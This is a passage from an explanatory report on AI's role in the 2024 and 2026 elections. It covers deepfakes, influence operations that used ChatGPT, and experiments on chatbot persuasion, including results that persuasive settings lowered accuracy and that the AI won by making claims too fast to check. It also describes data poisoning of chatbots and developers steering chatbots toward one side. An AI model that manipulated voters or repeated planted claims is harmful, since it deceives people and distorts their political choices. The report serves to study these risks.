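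The United States had much more AI misinformation, though the institute still called the volume moderate. *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, a summary of the research by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes how the institute tracked three of the best-known American deepfakes. A parody video of Harris peaked after Elon Musk shared it, and the ten most influential accounts that spread it all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans, not bots. Another video showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt to assassinate Trump. Three news organizations and a fact-checker were among its ten biggest amplifiers, even though the media clearly reported it as fake. In a survey, 48 percent of Americans said political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. But people often misjudge what influenced them, and the researchers thought the deepfakes had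 more likely hardened existing views.

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. Their *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that half the cases involved no intent to deceive. For example, one California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI clone of it to talk to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated the cost of getting the same result without AI, such as by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. The estimated cost was never more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, whose catalogue of misinformation about the US election had seven times as many "cheap fakes" (media deceptively edited or relabeled without AI) as AI-generated items.

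Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted before 2024 that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, so they were checking their own forecast. Their cost estimate is persuasive for a single video but less so for ten thousand different messages, and it does not apply to conversations.

Meta reported similar findings. *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) says that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of all fact-checked misinformation on Meta's services during the major 2024 elections it covers. Fact-checkers rate only some posts and do not always recognize AI content, so the true share could be higher. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also reported that the company's image generator had refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the same five politicians, more than twice OpenAI's number. He concluded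 that Meta's existing policies had been sufficient, though as a Meta executive he had an interest in that conclusion.

US intelligence agencies, which had no AI product to defend, assessed AI's role in foreign influence operations six weeks before the vote. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) said that Russia and Iran were using generative AI to speed up and improve parts of their work, but that it had not revolutionized influence operations. At a briefing covered by Connecticut Public (2024), an official called AI a "malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool." Several of the most prominent foreign fakes that autumn did not need AI. In one, a Russian network hired an actor to claim on video that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run.

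*The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), a survey by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, provides good evidence that AI use was widespread, which is consistent with the other studies. It covers 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections, and four-fifths of those countries had at least one. The survey also found that 69 percent of the incidents were "described as having a harmful role", but this figure measures how people portrayed them. The panel built its database from media reports, and journalists are more likely to write about a malicious deepfake than a translated speech. Inga Trauthig, who led the analysis, said in IPIE (2025) that AI's effect on any particular election remained difficult to measure.

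### The strongest cases of harm

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had hired a New Orleans street magician to make the recording, which the magician said took him 20 minutes and cost $1 (Tuquero, 2024, *'Not the AI election'*). OpenAI had not released its voice-cloning tool to the public, so the voice almost certainly came from another company's software, and OpenAI's election rules could not have prevented the call.

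Within days the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls, and it later fined the consultant $6 million. Nobody knows how many people stayed home because of the call. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an impersonator could have recorded the same message, and that it worked only on people who believed the president was calling to ask them not to vote. The call is still the clearest American case of using AI to try to keep people from voting, and apparently nobody repeated it on that scale.

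Politicians also used AI as an excuse. Trump said that a real photograph of the crowd at a Harris rally and a montage of his own gaffes were AI-generated. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported on his offensive comments on a porn forum. Other people claimed that Biden's televised withdrawal from the race was fake, citing his skin color. In Britain, a candidate's profile picture looked edited, so people decided he did not exist and abused him online. Politicians who dismiss real evidence as fake benefit from what researchers call the liar's dividend. It requires only that the audience knows AI can make fakes, so restrictions on image generators can't prevent it. Warnings about deepfakes may make it worse.

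Some of the harm from AI had little to do with election results. Deepfake pornography targeted female British politicians during the 2024 campaign, and many of them said it distressed them. Stockwell warned that more such cases could discourage women from standing for office.

### Why was the visible effect so small?

One explanation is that people overstated the threat. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the hard part of an influence operation is getting anyone to see the material, and AI only makes the writing easier. They also think that people seek out misinformation that fits their existing views, and that crude fakes are good enough for this. Storm-2035 fits this account, since it had plenty of articles and almost no readers. So does Microsoft's observation in August 2024, quoted by the Atlantic Council (2024), that many foreign operators had tried AI and then gone back to simple edits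 and fake logos.

Another explanation is that the warnings and safeguards worked. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University professor who helped build a database of political deepfakes, told Tuquero that detection efforts, public awareness and bans had all mattered. Sixteen US states had passed laws on AI in elections. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) notes that people quickly exposed the deepfakes that appeared in New Hampshire and in Taiwan's January election. Officials and journalists were ready partly because of warnings like Altman's.

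ChatGPT's refusals are unlikely to be the main reason, though, because anyone whose request was refused could have used a more permissive tool. Midjourney had done much worse than ChatGPT in the safeguard tests that spring, and PolitiFact found that Meta AI easily produced pictures supporting the false rumor that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets. If safeguards had been the only obstacle, the weaker tools should have produced the flood. Public suspicion and quick debunking may have mattered more, but there was no comparable election without them to test this.

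The measurements may also have missed what Altman feared, because nearly all of them begin with something that someone noticed in public. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026), which combined two databases of AI use in the 2024 elections, describes its subject as uses that "came to public attention". If a campaign had used AI to write a different message to each of 100,000 voters, none of these databases would include it unless a recipient complained or an insider talked. Finding an audience would also be less of a problem, because campaigns already have voters' phone numbers and email addresses. ChatGPT could help write such messages despite OpenAI's rules, and The Washington Post had shown in 2023 that it would write appeals aimed at specific voters.

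There were a few hints of preparation for this kind of targeting. The Turing Institute found Chinese-linked accounts running polls on campaign issues to collect demographic information about American voters. These hints are not evidence that targeting had an effect. Most likely, the threat from mass-produced fakes was overstated and public warnings helped somewhat. The election record provides very little evidence either way about private persuasion, and controlled experiments are a better guide to it.

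### Did the pattern hold in 2026?

It partly held for foreign influence operations, although their methods improved. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One produced comments and images blaming AI data centers for higher electricity prices, and the other attacked US tariffs. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operators' own activity.

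In August, OpenAI reported a more elaborate Russian campaign to promote the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community in Israel with an index of national sovereignty that favored Russia. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles checked on the institute's website were copies of work published elsewhere. ChatGPT was used to write promotional posts, not the articles. The posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of Category Three, meaning there were some signs that it had reached real audiences. That is one category above all four of the 2024 operations with election content, although this campaign was not mainly about elections.

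The Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, as Ahmed recounts. This was a better way to reach readers because those outlets already had audiences, while few people visited the news sites that Storm-2035 had built. It also meant that AI-written text got past editors as well as readers.

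The largest change was in domestic advertising. By October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project thought this total was almost certainly too low because AI is hard to detect. Chris Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026) reported that Republican campaigns were behind the vast majority of the ads. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". One of the main reasons for AI's small effect in 2024 was the difficulty of finding an audience, which campaigns that can pay for airtime do not face. The dollar figure measures how much AI material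 voters may have seen, but not how many changed their votes.

Experts also expected doubts about real images to get worse. Josephine Walker (2026) reported in September, in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, that experts feared voters would stop believing authentic pictures as well as fall for fake ones.

Voters were also starting to get election information directly from AI. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already received election details in an AI search summary. Only 1 percent called AI their most credible source. Consultants on both sides now study how chatbots describe candidates and which sources they cite, and a progressive group has launched a service that recommends ways to change those descriptions. In a study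 of the 2025 elections, CETaS, the Turing Institute's security research center, described more covert data-poisoning attacks, in which someone plants false material where a chatbot is likely to pick it up. A voter who then asks the chatbot about a candidate may get the planted claim in a private answer, without seeing the propaganda it came from.

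## Does research support the fear of one-to-one persuasion?

Altman's fear combines several claims that researchers can test separately. A conversation with an AI has to change people's political views, and the change has to last until they vote. The AI has to be more persuasive than the people and advertisements that campaigns already use, and it has to reach enough voters to matter. Altman also expected an AI to be more persuasive if it knew a lot about the person. Experiments now provide good evidence that AI is persuasive in conversation. But the evidence that personalization makes it more persuasive is weak, the changes in people's views mostly fade within months, and it is doubtful that a campaign could get enough voters to talk to an AI.

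### Does a conversation change political views?

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment run during the 2024 presidential campaign. In it, 2,306 Americans discussed the race with an AI system, built on GPT-4o and other models, that argued for either Harris or Trump. Participants marked their preference between the candidates on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. After adjusting for starting preferences, the two groups ended 2.9 points apart, a gap that combines the effects of the two opposing chatbots. The researchers also asked how people would vote if the election were that day. Support for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among those who talked to the pro-Harris AI, and support for Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump AI.

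These changes are small, but political advertising typically shifts vote choice by less than one point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The effects were much larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where similar conversations left the opposing groups about 10 points apart. The researchers suggest that a few more facts made less difference to Americans because they had already heard so much about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris.

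Much of the AI's persuasive effect came from facts, or at least claims that sounded like facts. When the researchers told the AI not to use facts and evidence, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by about three-quarters in Poland.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, reached the same conclusion on a much larger scale. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. On average, the AI moved opinion 9.4 points toward its assigned position, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in a discussion than in a 200-word message, which supports Altman's emphasis on interactivity.

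The researchers then looked for what made some models more persuasive than others. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Training also mattered, as two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and then sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A propagandist would therefore not need access to a leading company's best model.

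The more persuasive settings tended to make the AI less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that fact-checking rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. But the falsehoods probably weren't what persuaded people, since another model became less accurate and no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up.

Most of these experiments measured opinions, not actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behavior, including signing real petitions. However, the conversations that change opinions most are not necessarily the ones that get people to act, so a 10-point change in opinion is a poor guide to how many votes would change.

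### Does it help to know the person?

The best-known evidence for this fear is *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), a working paper later published in Nature Human Behaviour. In the study, 820 people held short online debates against either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received personal information about the participant. When GPT-4 had this information, participants had 81.7 percent higher odds of moving toward their opponent's view than people who debated a human. If 40 percent of people moved toward a human opponent, for example, about 55 percent would move toward GPT-4. Without the personal information, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

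Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no benefit from personalization in their 2025 experiments. They gave models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also trained them on details such as age, gender and party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues told the AI to use arguments with broad appeal instead of tailoring them to the person. They found no significant loss of persuasion, although the test was too small to rule out a moderate loss.

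These results conflict less than they seem to. Salvi's main figure compares a personalized AI with a human, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had without personal information. The other two studies compared AI with and without personalization, which is a better test of what personalization adds. Salvi also found that GPT-4's advantage over humans was significant with personal information and not significant without it, but this doesn't prove that the information made the difference, especially with only 820 people divided among several conditions.

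Conversation may also make it less useful for a chatbot to have personal information in advance. People tell the chatbot what they think, and it can answer their objections without knowing their age or party. The experiments mostly tested whether adding personal information made the chatbot more persuasive.

The question isn't entirely settled. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither microtargeted nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They therefore also disagree with Hackenburg's team about the value of conversation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites studies in which messages fitted to people's personalities or values did better than generic ones. The largest experiment deserves the most weight, and it suggests that knowing a few facts about a voter adds little to a model's persuasiveness.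 But none of these experiments gave a model anything close to the lifetime of online writing that Altman imagined an AI using.

### Is AI better than people and advertisements?

Early results suggested that chatbots persuade people about as well as videos do. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared the two in two experiments with more than 10,000 participants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher supporting college aid for undocumented immigrants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements on three issues.

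A year later, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven newer models changed attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. Better models are one likely reason, but the instructions may matter as much. Chen's team told its chatbots to listen, show compassion and build rapport, and the chatbots typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation. In Hackenburg's 2025 experiments, a similar approach modeled on door-to-door canvassing was less effective than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

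The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its experiments covered 18,978 conversations and used models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The team recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them for research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. It also ran a tournament to find the most persuasive ordinary people, and hired professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

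| Persuader | Change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. Even so, no individual clearly outperformed the AI. Among people who had opposed the assigned position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

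Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost immediately, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were poor at spotting false claims, so a persuader can apparently win by making more claims than anyone has time to check.

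The AI also outperformed the canvassers at a task more familiar to them, raising money for Save the Children, a charity their firm had raised money for over several years. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

This is good evidence that current AI is better than skilled people at persuading strangers in typed conversations. It doesn't show that AI would do better than a friend, or than a canvasser speaking face to face. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, which a human campaigner could normally use to send prepared answers.

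### Does the effect last?

Some of it does, but much less after several months than after one.

| Study | Immediate effect | Time until follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US experiment | 2.9 points | More than a month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Varied by conversation | One month | 36 to 42 percent |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | About 13 points | Five weeks | About 5 points |
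| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 12.9 points | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 points |

The American figure is less certain than it looks. Lin's team estimated it by checking whether the people who changed most at first were still the most changed a month later. When they compared the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups again, the remaining difference in candidate preference was too small to distinguish from zero. They argue, plausibly, that the follow-up had too few people to detect an effect of that size, but the presidential result is still weaker than the others.

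In the 2026 experiments, the human persuaders' effect had disappeared by the follow-up, but a little of the AI's effect remained. A campaign would do best to hold its conversations shortly before people vote, or to repeat them. Researchers don't yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

### Could it reach enough voters?

Persuading a voter one-to-one requires getting that voter to talk. Experiments avoid this problem by paying people to take part. To test how many people would talk, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta that offered people $1 to chat with an AI. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisements, 73 (about 0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages.

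The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It multiplies the number of voters reached by the share who converse and the share who change their vote.

| Scenario | Voters reached | Share who converse | Share who change their vote | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' estimate | 130 million | 0.9% | 5% | 57,000 |
| Presidential race, just before the vote | 130 million | 0.9% | 2% | 23,000 |
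| Presidential race, a month before | 130 million | 0.9% | 0.7% | 8,000 |
| Voters' own chatbots take a side | 130 million | 20% | 2% | 520,000 |

The first row assumes that a campaign reaches about half of American adults. The 5 percent figure in that row comes from lasting support for an immigration policy, and opinions on a policy are probably easier to change than a vote for president. The second row uses roughly the change in vote choice that Lin's team found in the Harris–Trump race, and the last row assumes that a third of that change lasts a month. An extra 23,000 votes spread across the country would decide only an extremely close election.

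At the prices Chen's team paid, reaching 130 million people this way would cost about $4 million, which a presidential campaign could easily afford. Getting people to take part is harder, because more than 99 percent ignore the invitation or quit almost immediately.

Chen's team also estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. But the researchers assumed that advertisements would have only 1 percent of their experimental effect in real life, the lowest guess among 12 experts they surveyed, while chatbots would keep all of theirs. With the median expert's guess of 14 percent, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbots.

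This could change, because the one in five voters who planned to use AI to research a race (last row of the table) would start the conversation themselves. If their chatbots argued for one candidate as hard as those in the experiments did, the effect could be large. That is a big assumption, because ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to win votes, and users might notice if they were. But whoever controls a popular chatbot can reach voters much more easily than a campaign that has to recruit them.

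Campaigns may also find better ways to start conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to exchange text messages with the public. People who would never click on an advertisement may answer a text.

Even voters who talk to a chatbot may respond less than study participants did. In the published peer reviews of Lin's paper, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), one referee pointed out that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments. The researchers agreed that recruiting voters would be a major challenge, particularly the other side's supporters, whose views changed most in the experiments. Nature Asia (2025) noted that Lin's participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them. It is hard to say whether this made them easier or harder to persuade.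 Chen's team found that its chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI.

A real election also has opponents, whereas participants in these experiments heard from one chatbot and then answered the survey, with no rival to point out its errors. Both the pro-Harris and the pro-Trump AI gained votes for their candidates, so two campaigns with similar tools might largely cancel each other out. Persuasive AI would matter more if one side had a much better model, or if the model's developer decided which positions it would argue for.

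### How has OpenAI treated the risk?

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a process for tracking dangerous abilities in new models. Persuasion was one of four categories, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI graded models in each category from "low" to "critical", and rated o1 "medium" for persuasion.

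Chen and colleagues criticized OpenAI for basing that rating mainly on how persuasive people judged a message to be, rather than on whether it changed anyone's mind. Earlier research had found that the two rarely match, so the rating could have been far too high or too low. The experiments by Lin's and Hackenburg's teams avoid this problem by measuring people's opinions before and after trying to persuade them.

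OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new abilities that could cause severe harm and tracks three categories instead of four. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or handle it through its existing rules, which then included the ban on campaigning.

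OpenAI had a reasonable case for the change. Moving opinion by a few points is far less dangerous than helping someone build a biological weapon, so a framework for extreme dangers may be the wrong place for persuasion. But the category had given OpenAI a reason to measure persuasion before releasing a model, and the company could have fixed its flawed test instead of dropping the category. Much of the best evidence that AI can beat skilled human persuaders appeared after the decision.

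Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. His objection was general, but it applies to persuasion. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train the version of GPT-4o that picked the most persuasive replies.
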